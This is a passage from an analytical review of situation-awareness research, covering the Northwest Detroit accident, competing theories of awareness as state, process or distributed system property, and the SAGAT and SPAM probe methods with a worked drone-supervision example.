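Adams and Pew use the accident to show how easily a crew can lose track of a waiting task. In their account, the crew began the pre-flight checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they had verified the flaps. Other problems then distracted them. They were confused about which taxiway to use, the runway direction had just changed, and they didn't receive the weather and runway conditions until they were taxiing. After take-off, they mistook the effects of the retracted flaps for windshear, a sudden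 change in the wind.

The official investigation doesn't support the first part of this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the cockpit voice recording shows that the crew never called for or carried out the taxi checklist, which began with checking the flaps and slats. They had completed an earlier checklist before starting the engines, though not in the way the airline prescribed. So nobody interrupted them partway through the checklist that covered the flaps.

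Something may still have interrupted the first officer before he set the flaps, which he would normally have done soon after the aircraft began to taxi. At about that time he had to write down a recorded bulletin of airport information and then look up whether the aircraft was light enough for its new runway. The investigators couldn't establish why he didn't lower the flaps. They thought he might have waited on purpose, in case the new runway needed a different setting.

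They thought the crew then came to believe the checklist was complete. First officers at the airline lowered the flaps at about the same point on every flight, and by the time this one had finished with the bulletin and the weight charts, the aircraft was well past that point. He also had little to remind him, because a crew can begin the taxi checklist at almost any time while taxiing. Other checklists are prompted by specific events, such as closing the cabin door, starting the last engine or reaching the line at the edge of the runway.

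In Adams and Pew's account, the crew lost track of an unfinished task, but in the investigators' account they probably thought they had finished it. This corrected version arguably fits the theory better. Implicit focus includes a crew's knowledge of how a normal departure goes, and in a normal departure the flaps are down by then. The crew could have taken this for granted without either pilot thinking about it.

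In the notation above, $K$ contained "the flaps are set", $G$ was to find the right taxiway and get away, and the resulting samples didn't include the flap indicator. Ideal awareness would have included the flaps' position, because the indicator was there to read. During the take-off itself, though, the relevant indicators were outside or at the edge of the area pilots normally watch.

The crew did get one hint when the automatic throttle wouldn't engage at first. They hadn't put the thrust computer into take-off mode, another item on the taxi checklist. They corrected this by the time the aircraft reached 100 knots, but didn't discover that they had missed the rest of the checklist. An alarm should also have warned them that the aircraft wasn't ready for take-off, but the alarm had no power, for reasons the investigators never determined. Its silence would have strengthened the crew's belief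 that all was well.

The NTSB thought it reasonable to conclude that the crew blamed windshear for the stall warnings that began just after take-off. Controllers had warned them about windshear and thunderstorms were in sight, but there was no windshear. The mistake mattered because the procedure for escaping from windshear doesn't involve changing the flaps. Adams and Pew are right that better handling could have saved the aircraft, which would have cleared the pole by about 80 feet if the captain had kept the nose lower. But the aircraft was flyable for only 14 seconds, and the investigators thought it almost impossible to expect him to lower the nose when he was barely climbing.

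The accident is weaker evidence that assessment and other work compete for attention. The investigators accepted that the crew had been distracted, but they thought none of the distractions extraordinary for such experienced pilots and put more weight on the crew's casual use of checklists. The controller also cleared the aircraft onto the runway nearly two minutes before clearing it to take off. Competing tasks may explain why the first officer didn't lower the flaps at the usual time, but the crew's belief that everything was ready better explains why neither pilot noticed the omission later.

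Expectation may have misled some of the witnesses too, so that they saw, or later remembered, what a departing aircraft usually looks like. Two other Northwest first officers watched the aircraft from their own cockpits and recalled that its flaps were extended, and one added that this "is normal".

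## Theories that refuse or relocate the distinction

Adams, Tenney and Pew use one term for both the state and the process but treat them as two things. Some theorists think dividing them is a mistake, and others think researchers have looked for situation awareness in the wrong place.

### An accessible picture, kept current

Nadine Sarter and David Woods stay closest to Endsley. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* records their complaint that "situational awareness" had become a ubiquitous phrase without an accepted definition. In 1991 they defined it as the accessibility of "a comprehensive and coherent situation representation", which the operator keeps updating "in accordance with the results of recurrent situation assessments".

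Under Sarter and Woods's definition, which uses the word "accessibility", a pilot who heard that a taxiway was closed and has since stopped thinking about it can still be aware of the closure if she can bring it to mind when she needs it. But accessibility comes in degrees. One pilot may remember the closure as soon as she lands, and another only when she sees the barrier, and the definition doesn't specify how much prompting is too much.

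The rest of the definition adds a condition about how the operator maintains the picture. Read strictly, this condition excludes a controller who knows the situation at noon only from a briefing, because she is not yet updating that knowledge through assessments of her own. Endsley's definition counts her as aware.

Sarter and Woods had reasons to stress updating. Dominguez's paper in Vidulich and colleagues cites their point that information vital in one flight situation may hardly matter in another. She also cites their finding that pilots reporting unsafe conditions often attributed the problem to a poor sense of time. A pilot who falls behind the flight may have understood it very well ten minutes earlier.

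They depart only a little from a plain state definition. Situation awareness is still in the operator's mind, and "situation assessment" still refers to the activity. They also treat an adequate mental model as something an operator needs to achieve awareness, not as the awareness itself.

### Dominguez's definition of the whole loop

Dominguez wanted a single definition to unify the field, so she looked for themes that appeared in at least three of the fifteen definitions she had collected. From these she defined situation awareness as a loop of extracting information, integrating it into a picture, and using that picture to guide further search and anticipate events.

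Dominguez preferred "extraction" to "perception" because, she says, a pilot seeks out information rather than simply absorbing it. On a low-level bombing run, an experienced pilot knows what information the run requires and looks for it in the instruments, the view outside, the other crew members and his own knowledge of the mission. Dominguez acknowledges that Endsley also describes perception as active and cyclical, but she rejected Endsley's definition because its wording doesn't convey this.

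Dominguez argues for a single definition because the picture and the search for information continually change each other. Endsley accepts this too but still gives them separate names, so the argument shows only that a joint definition is possible. Dominguez also goes on to separate them, writing that extracting and integrating information and using the picture are the process, and that the picture is the product, whose quality depends on how well the process went.

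Her definition therefore keeps the distinction but uses "situation awareness" for both the process and the state of knowledge, so a pilot who searches diligently with a broken radar has good situation awareness in the first sense and poor situation awareness in the second.

Dominguez also saw that a definition of this kind might turn into a description of human information processing in general, and hers comes close. A cook with three pans on the stove extracts information, combines it with what she knows, decides which lid to lift next and anticipates when the rice will be done. The cook may have situation awareness, but then the definition does little to distinguish it from paying attention to any changing task.

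She claimed only that her definition was useful, and agreed with two earlier writers on workload that definitions can't be correct or incorrect. Her own research team had started with a different definition, which Vidulich adopted in an earlier paper in the same volume. That definition includes the capability to carry out tasks, which Endsley and Dominguez both leave out.

### Smith and Hancock's third thing

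Kip Smith and Peter Hancock (1995) attack the division most directly. In *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, they call it artificial and contentious to say that awareness is exclusively knowledge or exclusively process. They think the dispute has more to do with general approaches to studying human behaviour than with situation awareness.

The title of their article gives their definition: situation awareness is adaptive, externally directed consciousness. In an earlier version, printed in Gilson and colleagues, they define consciousness as the part of a person's knowledge-generating behaviour that the person can control intentionally. It is externally directed when its goal lies in the environment, which rules out introspection. It is adaptive when the person has become experienced enough to match the demands of the task.

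Smith and Hancock start from the perceptual cycle, in which knowledge and activity each produce the other, so neither alone seems to qualify as situation awareness. They identify situation awareness with what stays constant throughout the cycle, which is the person's capacity to direct consciousness so as to perform competently in whatever situation arises. They treat up-to-date knowledge and well-directed action as products of this capacity.

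They explain the capacity by distinguishing competence from performance. Performance is what someone does in a particular situation, while competence is the underlying knowledge, which doesn't depend on the situation. For example, a controller uses the same competence every morning to form a different picture of the traffic.

Smith and Hancock support this with reports from controllers, who call their knowledge of the airspace "the picture". Experienced controllers often notice when they are losing it. Smith and Hancock conclude that situation awareness must be more than the picture, because it builds the picture and checks whether it is good enough.

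The observation suggests that controllers know something beyond the positions of aircraft, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition. A controller who realises that her knowledge is no longer adequate seems to be attending to her own mind, and Smith and Hancock exclude introspection. They could reply that something external prompts her to notice, such as a call from an aircraft she wasn't expecting. That would explain many cases, though perhaps not that of a controller who simply feels she is falling behind.

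Smith and Hancock keep the distinction between state and process. They say that situation awareness builds the picture, which makes sense only if situation awareness and the picture are different things, and building the picture is an activity that takes time. Their theory has a state, a process and a capacity that underlies both. They use the term "situation awareness" for the capacity, but this choice of name leaves the three distinct. They also describe situation awareness as a behaviour and as the process of forming a mental model.

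They are more convincing when they deny that awareness must be only a state or only a process, though it isn't clear that their opponents disagreed. They even name Endsley as someone who emphasises process, as Tenney and colleagues had done.

A capacity is also close to the "ability" that Dominguez rejected, because a gifted pilot can have it and still lose track of the situation on a given flight. Smith and Hancock avoid this problem by requiring the person to be using the capacity. On their definition, someone who is capable of situation awareness but isn't pursuing the task doesn't have it, and neither does someone who only watches. A retired controller who visits a tower and understands the traffic would therefore have none, even if she could answer every question about it. A person who oversees automation is a harder case, because the definition requires both seeking information and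 taking action, and for hours the right action may be to do nothing. The definition covers this person only if monitoring counts as acting.

Smith and Hancock's last requirement is a "normative arbiter", a source of goals and standards in the task environment. In air traffic control, it might be the rule about how far apart aircraft must stay. Without an arbiter, they argue, awareness would always be perfect, because whatever a person perceived would be the goal. That is too strong, since a hiker who chooses her own destination can still be wrong about where she is. But they are right that an investigator needs a standard other than the operator's own opinion. Endsley's list of what each job requires a person to know also provides one. Both approaches depend on the standard being a good one. If a plant's procedures require an operator to watch the pressure but the danger comes from the temperature,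 he can satisfy the arbiter completely and still miss the danger.

### Awareness in a system of people and tools

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker disagree with Endsley about where situation awareness is. According to the abstract of *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, psychologists place it in people's minds, engineers in the displays and other objects that people use, and systems ergonomists in the interaction between the two. Stanton and his co-authors take the last view and call their theory distributed situation awareness. *State-of-Science*, a review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues including Hancock and Eduardo Salas, defines it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". People may hold this knowledge, or devices may capture it.

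Stanton and colleagues take their clearest example from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how an airliner's crew and instruments share work such as remembering. As an aircraft descends, the crew must slow it in steps and adjust the flaps and slats at each one. In Hutchins's case the target speeds were 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Because the speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, the pilots look them up in a booklet for each landing and mark them on the airspeed dial with movable pointers called speed bugs, so they no longer need to remember them. Stanton and colleagues say the pilots couldn't report the speeds if asked, and question whether this means the pilots have poor situation awareness.

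Endsley need not say that pilots who don't remember the numerical speeds lack situation awareness, which would be a strange conclusion. The pilots have to know whether the needle has reached the next bug and which flap setting goes with it, and a careful analysis of the job would list those facts and leave out the numbers. The system view is more useful when something goes wrong. If a pilot puts a bug in the wrong place, both pilots may know exactly where the needle is and still fly at the wrong speed. Endsley could record this as a false belief about the speed, but to explain it an investigator would have to trace the number from the booklet to the dial.

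Distributed awareness allows people to know different things. The pilot who is flying and the pilot who is monitoring the systems may hear the same instruction from a controller and use it differently. Their awareness has to be compatible, meaning that their views fit together well enough for them to do their jobs. Stanton and colleagues call the exchanges that keep awareness compatible "transactions", which can be between two people, a person and a device, or two devices.

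In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley objects that the theory confuses the sources of awareness, such as displays, with awareness itself, which only a thinking decision maker can have. She also argues that if awareness belongs to the whole system, it would seem to be enough for the needed knowledge to exist somewhere in it, even if the person who has to act doesn't have it. Her own standard for a team is that each member must have the awareness that their responsibilities require.

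The reply to the second objection is that distributed awareness requires the right information to reach the right agent at the right time. Stanton and colleagues apply this to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over without understanding why. The system still contained a network of information, but key members of the system were relying on incompatible parts of that network. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the system as a whole had lost situation awareness. The subtitle of *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) makes the general claim that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

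This answers the charge that knowledge anywhere in the system would be enough. But to tell whether the right information reached the right pilot, an investigator must first work out what that pilot needed to know, which is where Endsley starts. The distributed theory seems to need something like her account for the people in the system. Stanton and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that the analysis must sometimes return to the individual and that no one theory is best for every problem.

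Her first objection is partly about the word "aware". Stanton and colleagues describe the automated systems of flight 447 as unaware of the airspeed, which adds little to saying that the systems had no reliable measurement of it. Stanton and colleagues expect the point to matter more as automation advances. They note that when human drivers and automated cars share a road, the drivers understand more about what other drivers may do, while the automated systems can measure distances and closing speeds more accurately. It is important to know how each could compensate for the other's weaknesses, but researchers can study this without deciding whether a car is aware of anything.

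The distinction between state and process still applies when awareness is attributed to the system instead of the person. At any moment, one can list what each pilot knows and what each instrument shows, and separately record the exchanges that led to this. The review's definition, "activated knowledge", sounds like a state, and the transactions that maintain it are a process.

### Lundberg's three linked parts

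In *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, Jonas Lundberg (2015) accepts all three ways of describing situation awareness and objects only to using them in isolation. Lundberg argues that states of awareness emerge when people explore a situation through a system, which may include colleagues, displays and the view from a window.

Lundberg divides the state into four parts. Objects are the things a person is aware of, such as an aircraft on the radar. A frame is the person's idea of what kind of situation this is, and implications are what the objects mean within that frame. The event horizon covers plans, expected developments and their timing. He thinks that Endsley's second level, comprehension, does not separate frames from implications. The difference matters when someone interprets every detail sensibly within the wrong frame, as the crew at Detroit did when they took the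 stall warnings for a sign of windshear.

Lundberg illustrates the framework with simulated air traffic control in Sweden. In one recording, a controller wearing eye-tracking glasses clears an aircraft to land. The controller looks at the aircraft's label on the radar, then at the wind display, whose reading goes straight to the pilot. The controller then looks along the runway and gives the clearance while still looking. Seeing something on the runway at the end of that look would have forced the controller to withdraw the clearance.

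The controller acquires this knowledge just as the task requires it and uses it at once. Lundberg infers that a test of what the controller remembered beforehand wouldn't predict how well the landing went, and that only carrying out the process ensures sound awareness. This is a good reason to choose the moment of measurement carefully, but not to reject a state definition, because the state that matters is whether the controller knows the runway is clear at the moment of clearance. Lundberg also accepts that controllers must remember or write down some things, such as a departure planned for ten minutes later.

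Lundberg's case for including the system rests on two runs of another scenario, in which an inexperienced pilot turns a light aircraft across the path of an arriving jet. In one run, the controller turned the jet and ended the conflict at once. In the other, the controller repeated instructions to the inexperienced pilot, who didn't understand them, and regained control about 15 seconds later by turning the jet. Lundberg concludes that the controller's choice of whom to involve affected how well the resulting system worked. That is plausible, but the runs illustrate the framework rather than test it, because different people acted as controller and one of them normally worked as a simulator pilot.

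The framework Lundberg calls holistic still depends on the distinction between states and processes, because he has to describe each of them to say that they depend on each other. He adds a warning that a list of what someone knows can mislead if it omits how they were about to update that knowledge and what they were using to do so.

### Whether awareness can be described apart from the situation

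Most of these disagreements are about where to draw a boundary, but Flach's objection is more fundamental. In his 2015 commentary, he describes the dispute over Endsley's model as the latest part of a long debate about the roles of mind and matter in cognitive science. On what he calls the triadic view, mind and matter interact as a single system that shapes human experience. If this view is right, an account of awareness must include the situation from the start.

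Endsley shares part of this view, since she too starts from what the job demands. In Gilson and colleagues, Smith and Hancock make the stronger claim that we learn much less from statements about the situation alone, or awareness alone, than from statements about how the two interact.

The example of a glider pilot who is losing height and looking for somewhere to land gives this claim some support. She needs to see whether a field is landable, which depends on the field, the wind, the glider and her own skill together, rather than on the field alone or on what she thinks. Because landability is still a fact she can be right or wrong about, Endsley can include it in what the pilot knows, provided that whoever checks her answer takes all four factors into account.

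Hitchcock, in Gilson and colleagues, doubts that researchers should be so confident in the measurements they compare with an operator's picture. Even an aircraft's altitude has different values depending on whether it is measured from the ground or from sea level. Researchers can deal with this by saying which they mean, but it is harder to deal with an operator who changes the situation. If a controller foresees that two aircraft will come too close and turns one of them away, an investigator who compares her projection with the later radar record would wrongly count it as an error. The investigator has to read the projection as a claim about what would have happened without her intervention, and can't assess that claim without considering what she was able to do.

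We can describe a person's awareness apart from the situation to the extent that we can write down what they believe. Whether those beliefs are true, or are the ones that matter, depends on the situation and often on the person's place in it. This dependence is compatible with Endsley's definition, but it makes the standard of comparison harder to establish than the phrase "what is going on" suggests.

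An investigator would need different evidence to apply each theory:

| Theory | What the term names | Where it resides | What an investigator would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Current knowledge of a changing situation | The person's mind | What the person knows, compared with the facts |
| Adams, Tenney and Pew | The active schema and the working of the perceptual cycle | The person's mind and exploration | What the person knows, where they look, and how each changes the other |
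| Sarter and Woods | The accessibility of a regularly updated representation | The person's mind | What the person can bring to mind when needed, and whether they keep it current |
| Dominguez | Extracting and integrating information, and using the resulting picture | The person's mind and activity | The search for information and the picture it produces |
| Smith and Hancock | A capacity, in use, to direct consciousness towards the task | The interaction of person and environment | Competent action across varied situations, judged by the task's own standards |
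| Stanton, Salmon and Walker | Activated knowledge for a task within a system | People, tools and their interactions | Who or what holds which information, and the exchanges between them |
| Lundberg | States that emerge from exploring a situation through a system | People and the surroundings they work through | Knowledge, exploration and exchanges together, as the task unfolds |

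## Measuring the state with questions

Researchers who define situation awareness as knowledge can measure it with probes, which are questions about the situation whose correct answers they can establish independently. A probe has to measure what the operator knew at a particular moment, which is difficult because the question can prompt the operator to look for the answer.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) stops the task and hides the displays before questioning begins. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, instead lets the task continue and allows the operator to look at the displays while answering.

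### Deciding what to ask

The researcher first has to work out what the operator needs to know. Endsley does this with a goal-directed task analysis, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends to military testers. Analysts interview people who know the job, list their goals, and identify the decisions that each goal involves. For each decision, they write down what information the operator needs, how the operator must combine it, and what the operator must foresee. These requirements correspond to the three levels of situation awareness.

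Endsley and Rodgers (1994) carried out such an analysis for controllers in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*. The analysis produces probes by turning each thing a controller needs to know into a question. For example, to keep aircraft apart, a controller has to decide whether to turn an aircraft. That requires knowing where the nearby aircraft are and how high they are flying (Level 1), whether any two are already too close (Level 2), and whether any two soon will be (Level 3).

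The accuracy of a SAGAT score depends on this list. If the list includes facts that operators can safely ignore, competent operators will score badly. If it leaves out a danger the experts missed, operators unaware of that danger can still get full marks. The list also takes a lot of work to produce, and a researcher who moves from control towers to power stations has to make a new one.

### How a SAGAT session runs

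Endsley's paper on SAGAT in Garland and Endsley gives detailed instructions. After some practice at answering probes, a session goes roughly like this:

1. The simulation runs for at least three to five minutes, so that participants can build up a picture of the situation.
2. The experimenter freezes it at a random time and blanks the displays.
3. Participants answer a random selection of probes from the full list, without talking to each other. They guess if they are unsure.
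4. After a set time, the simulation resumes whether or not they have finished. Stops of two minutes have caused no undue difficulty.
5. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record of the frozen moment. Where the computer has no answer, as may happen at Levels 2 and 3, an expert who has seen all the information supplies one.

The random timing matters because participants in an earlier study could predict freezes that coincided with particular events. The choice of questions matters for a similar reason. If every question in a study of a new fuel gauge were about fuel, pilots would watch the fuel, and their scores might improve only because they had stopped watching something else.

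Participants also have to answer probes that seem unimportant to them. They may not have noticed the aircraft that makes a question important. If the experimenter asked only about urgent matters, participants would learn from the questions where to look when the simulation resumed. Endsley encourages guessing because experienced operators rely on assumptions about what is normal when they make real decisions.

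An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance around the true value. Endsley suggests that a pilot might be allowed an error of 10 miles per hour in groundspeed. An unanswered probe counts as wrong, but probes that the experimenter didn't ask at that freeze are left out of the calculation.

### Six drones and ten probes

In an invented example, a supervisor oversees six drones searching a coast for a missing boat. The simulation freezes, her screen goes blank, and she answers ten probes. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 metres for altitude, 5 percentage points for battery charge or 2 metres per second for speed.

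| Level | Probe | Her answer | The facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How high is drone 2? | 120 m | 115 m | 1 |
| 1 | How much charge does drone 4 have? | 40% | 42% | 1 |
| 1 | How fast is drone 5 flying? | 12 m/s | 11 m/s | 1 |
| 1 | Which drone is furthest north? | Drone 6 | Drone 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Which drones are off their planned paths? | None | Drone 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Which drone has the least charge to spare for the flight home? | Drone 4 | Drone 1 | 0 |
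| 2 | Are drones 2 and 5 a safe distance apart? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Which drone will have to turn back first? | Drone 4 | Drone 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Will any two drones come too close in the next two minutes? | No | Yes, 3 and 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Will drone 2 finish its search before it has to return? | Yes | Yes | 1 |

She scores 6 out of 10: 4 out of 4 for perception, 1 out of 3 for comprehension and 1 out of 3 for projection. She can read her instruments but has little idea what the readings mean for the search.

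A second supervisor might also score 6, with 2 out of 4 for perception and 2 out of 3 at each of the higher levels. He is vague about speeds and altitudes but knows better than the first supervisor which drones are heading for trouble. Most people would rather have him in charge, but a designer who saw only the totals would have no reason to treat the two supervisors differently.

The total also depends on how many probes of each level the researcher includes. If each supervisor's success rate at each level stayed the same, a list with eight probes at Level 1 and one at each of the other levels would give her about 87 per cent and him about 53. A list with two probes at Level 1 and four at each of the other levels would give her about 47 per cent and him about 63.

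Individual probes are more informative still. Drone 4 has the lowest charge, but drone 1 is further from home and has to fly back into the wind. The supervisor judged them by charge alone, so she lost a point at Level 2 and another at Level 3. She also hadn't noticed that drone 3 was off course, so she couldn't foresee that it would come close to drone 6. Her four wrong answers come from these two mistakes, and a display that showed how far each drone could still fly would probably correct the first.

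Ten answers from one freeze are far too few for a real study. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers per probe for each design have been enough when the same people try all the designs. She had tried up to three freezes in a 15-minute run without ill effect. At that rate, a researcher who asked every probe at every freeze would need at least ten runs per design. Guessing also affects the scores, since someone who knew nothing could expect to get half the yes-or-no probes right.

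Some evidence suggests that it matters whether questions separate knowledge of the present from knowledge of the future. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, tested twelve air traffic control instructors in simulated traffic. Those who knew more about the future had fewer control actions left to carry out at the end of a run, while those who knew more about the present had more left. The researchers suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. A single total would have combined two kinds of knowledge with opposite relationships to performance. But the study had only twelve participants and used a statistical procedure that admitted fairly weak predictors, so the result could easily fail to replicate.

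An earlier chess study by Durso's group is consistent with this. Questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game separated masters from intermediate players.

### When the operator can look up the answer

In the 1999 study, a SPAM probe began with a telephone call. When the controller picked up, the experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower. The radar display stayed on, so the controller could usually find the answer. The researchers therefore mainly scored how long the controller took to respond, and they treated a faster answer as a sign of better awareness.

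SAGAT interrupts the perceptual cycle by blanking the displays, so the operator can't sample new information and has to answer from what she already knows. SPAM lets her take another sample before answering.

Suppose the drone supervisor doesn't have drone 2's altitude in mind but can find it on her screen in two seconds. She would answer a question about it incorrectly under SAGAT, but correctly and fairly quickly under SPAM. Whether she knew the altitude depends on the definition of situation awareness.

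On Endsley's definition, the operator didn't know the altitude before she looked it up. She knew only where the screen shows altitudes, which is background knowledge. Sarter and Woods's definition seems to give the same answer, because it requires an accessible representation in the operator's mind, and hers didn't yet include the altitude. Adams, Tenney and Pew could say that the altitude was missing from the product, but that her quick search shows the process was working.

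The other theories are less strict. Dominguez includes extracting information in awareness, so looking up the altitude counts. Smith and Hancock would credit the supervisor with awareness if she looked things up competently whenever the task required it. Stanton and colleagues would ask whether the altitude, which the screen already holds, reaches her when she needs it. Lundberg would also consider the timing, as with the controller who checks the runway while clearing an aircraft to land.

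Durso and colleagues partly agree with this second group. They argue that awareness may sometimes consist of knowing where to find something, such as an aircraft's call sign, which a controller needs only when she wants to speak to the pilot. They add that controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at answering SAGAT probes about information that would normally be in front of them. It would be strange to conclude from this that experienced controllers don't know what is going on.

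A gap in an operator's knowledge matters more when nothing would prompt her to look for the information. A controller who wants to call an aircraft will look up its call sign, so she loses little by not remembering it. The supervisor could also have found drone 3's position in two seconds, but she had no reason to check, and the drone would have kept drifting. A SPAM probe about drone 3 would have given her a reason to check, and her quick, correct answer would have concealed the problem.

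SPAM is therefore most likely to overestimate awareness of things operators have to notice for themselves, and SAGAT is most likely to underestimate awareness of things they can safely look up. Endsley can avoid much of SAGAT's error by not asking about call signs. This requires an analysis that separates what operators must have in mind from what they only need to be able to find, and interviews may not always reveal the difference.

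### What response time measures

A response time includes everything the operator does before answering. Three supervisors might each receive a SPAM probe about drone 4's charge. The first remembers the charge and answers in 1.5 seconds. The second doesn't know it but knows the screen well and finds it in 2.5 seconds. The third remembers it but is typing a command, so she takes 4 seconds to answer. Ranking them by speed puts the third last, even though she knew the answer and the second had to look it up.

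Response times therefore depend on the operator's knowledge, her skill at searching the display, and her workload. Researchers can remove part of the effect of workload by starting the timer only after she has picked up the phone, as Durso and colleagues did, but she may still be thinking about her other tasks. A display that is easier to search would also shorten response times without changing what operators had in mind beforehand. A designer might welcome the faster responses, but they wouldn't show better situation awareness as Endsley defines it.

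SPAM lets operators choose when to take a question. They will tend to answer when things are quiet, so it may miss the busy moments when they are most likely to have lost track of the situation. Green and colleagues also describe SPAM as measuring the time taken to give correct answers, so an operator who got only the easy questions right could have a fast average time.

Response time is still useful. In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues used both SPAM and SAGAT with pilots who simulated an approach to Dallas/Fort Worth while managing their own spacing. How quickly the pilots answered predicted how much their airspeed varied in the SPAM runs, and how accurately they answered predicted it in the SAGAT runs. Both scores are therefore related to how the pilots flew, but this doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

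### How well the two methods detect differences

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Measuring Situation Awareness*, the 2026 review of reviews by Laura Moens and colleagues. They searched five databases and found 14 systematic reviews, which together cover at least 477 primary studies and 38 measurement tools. Most of the tools had little evidence of quality. Probes had the most evidence, especially SAGAT, which Moens and colleagues suggest as the current best practice.

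Much of their case rests on Endsley's 2021 comparison of SAGAT and SPAM. She counted how often each method detected a difference that researchers had reason to expect, such as one between experts and novices or between two levels of automation. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, she found that SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies and SPAM in 64 per cent of the studies that used it. SAGAT's figure was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes, enough participants, and separate analysis of each level or probe. Endsley devised SAGAT, so she isn't a neutral judge, but other researchers can check her counts against the studies.

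It is fairer to compare SAGAT's 85.5 per cent with SPAM's 64, because the figure of 94 excludes weaker SAGAT studies and the SPAM figure has no equivalent filter. Requiring enough participants would make almost any measure look more sensitive. Still, SAGAT seems to have done well even when researchers departed from the instructions. The percentages imply that it detected the expected difference in about 70 of the 88 excluded studies, or 80 per cent.

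In Garland and Endsley, Gary Reid, who had spent years developing measures of mental workload, argues that a measure should detect differences where they exist and show none where they don't. Endsley's percentages cover only the first requirement. They also depend on the researchers' expectations being right. If researchers expected a new display to help and it didn't, a SAGAT study that correctly found no benefit would count against SAGAT.

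Another test is whether people with better scores perform better. Green and colleagues report that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Endsley's theory predicts this result, but a mediocre measure of something that strongly affects performance could also produce it.

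### Is SAGAT a memory test?

Critics object that blanking the displays turns a test of awareness into a test of memory. Endsley found, however, that participants could answer probes for up to five or six minutes after a freeze without their memory decaying. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that her later meta-analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory.

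These findings make it unlikely that people do well on SAGAT just because they have good memories. But answers given in front of a blank screen must still depend on memory. Endsley can accept this because her definition of awareness includes what an operator remembers about the situation. The objection is stronger against probes about information that operators deliberately leave on the display, like the target speeds that airline pilots mark with speed bugs.

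SPAM doesn't escape the problem completely either. Some of its probes are about past events that may no longer be on the screen.

### Does asking change the answer?

A freeze interrupts the task, and participants who expect one might prepare for it. Endsley tested whether this affects performance with six former military fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled fighters. Before a third of the missions, she told them there would be no freeze. Before the rest, she told them there might be one, and half of those missions had one. Neither freezes nor the possibility of one made a significant difference to how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down or how often the pilots were shot down.

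This evidence is reassuring but not strong. The pilots lost slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, and a study of six people could easily miss a real effect. The analysis treated the 90 missions as independent, although each pilot flew 15 of them. Kills and losses are also crude indicators. A probe about fuel might make a pilot check the fuel more often for the next few minutes, which would change his awareness without affecting who won the fight.

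Endsley's 2021 comparison covers more studies. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, 6 of the 15 SPAM studies she examined found that the probes harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 SAGAT studies found harm. If the two methods were equally disruptive, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But with only 11 SAGAT studies, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as one in five, even though none of them found any. Other reviews have warned that freezes may affect performance and alter awareness, and a study in construction found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

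People can also learn from the probes what to look for. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control directed simulated traffic. Most of them answered three questions by phone every two minutes, and a control group answered none in the first session. The questions affected how the students handled the traffic, and the effect depended on which level of situation awareness the questions were about. In a second session, only the students whose earlier questions had all been about the future kept the strategy they had developed. Beginners are probably easier to influence than working controllers, and these students were asked unusually many questions.

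Better experiments can't remove one limitation of freezing, which is that nobody can freeze a real aircraft in flight. Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, acknowledge in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025) that this limits SAGAT's use outside simulators. Green and colleagues have the same difficulty with military tests, which are supposed to resemble combat, so they suggest running short separate exercises that testers can stop to ask questions. These exercises give good information about what soldiers know during them, but that may differ from what soldiers know in the main test.

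### Thin evidence of reliability

A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Green and colleagues say that meta-analyses show both SAGAT and SPAM are reliable, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* found much less support. One review looked for evidence on SAGAT's reliability in five studies and found it in two, where it was positive but of low quality. It found none for SPAM or other probes that researchers ask while a task is running.

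One study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values between 0.373 and 0.723 for SAGAT. This statistic measures how far people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. A low value is less clearly a problem for SAGAT than it would be for an arithmetic test, because a nurse can know a patient's blood pressure without knowing when the next dose is due.

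Asking the same people again is not straightforward either, because situation awareness is supposed to change. Reid describes a similar difficulty with workload. A man did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday and rated the second session much harder. He had been ill in bed all weekend. The change in his rating could have been a measurement error or an accurate report that the task was harder for a sick man.

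Reid is right that some of the variation in such scores is real, but researchers can't assume that all of it is. If they could always attribute an inconsistent result to a change in awareness, nothing would count as evidence that a measure was unreliable. They could test reliability by asking about the same fact in two ways during a single freeze, when the situation can't have changed. Endsley also cites a study in which four people had consistent SAGAT scores across two sets of trials. The result is encouraging, but the study was very small.

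### Why self-ratings give different results

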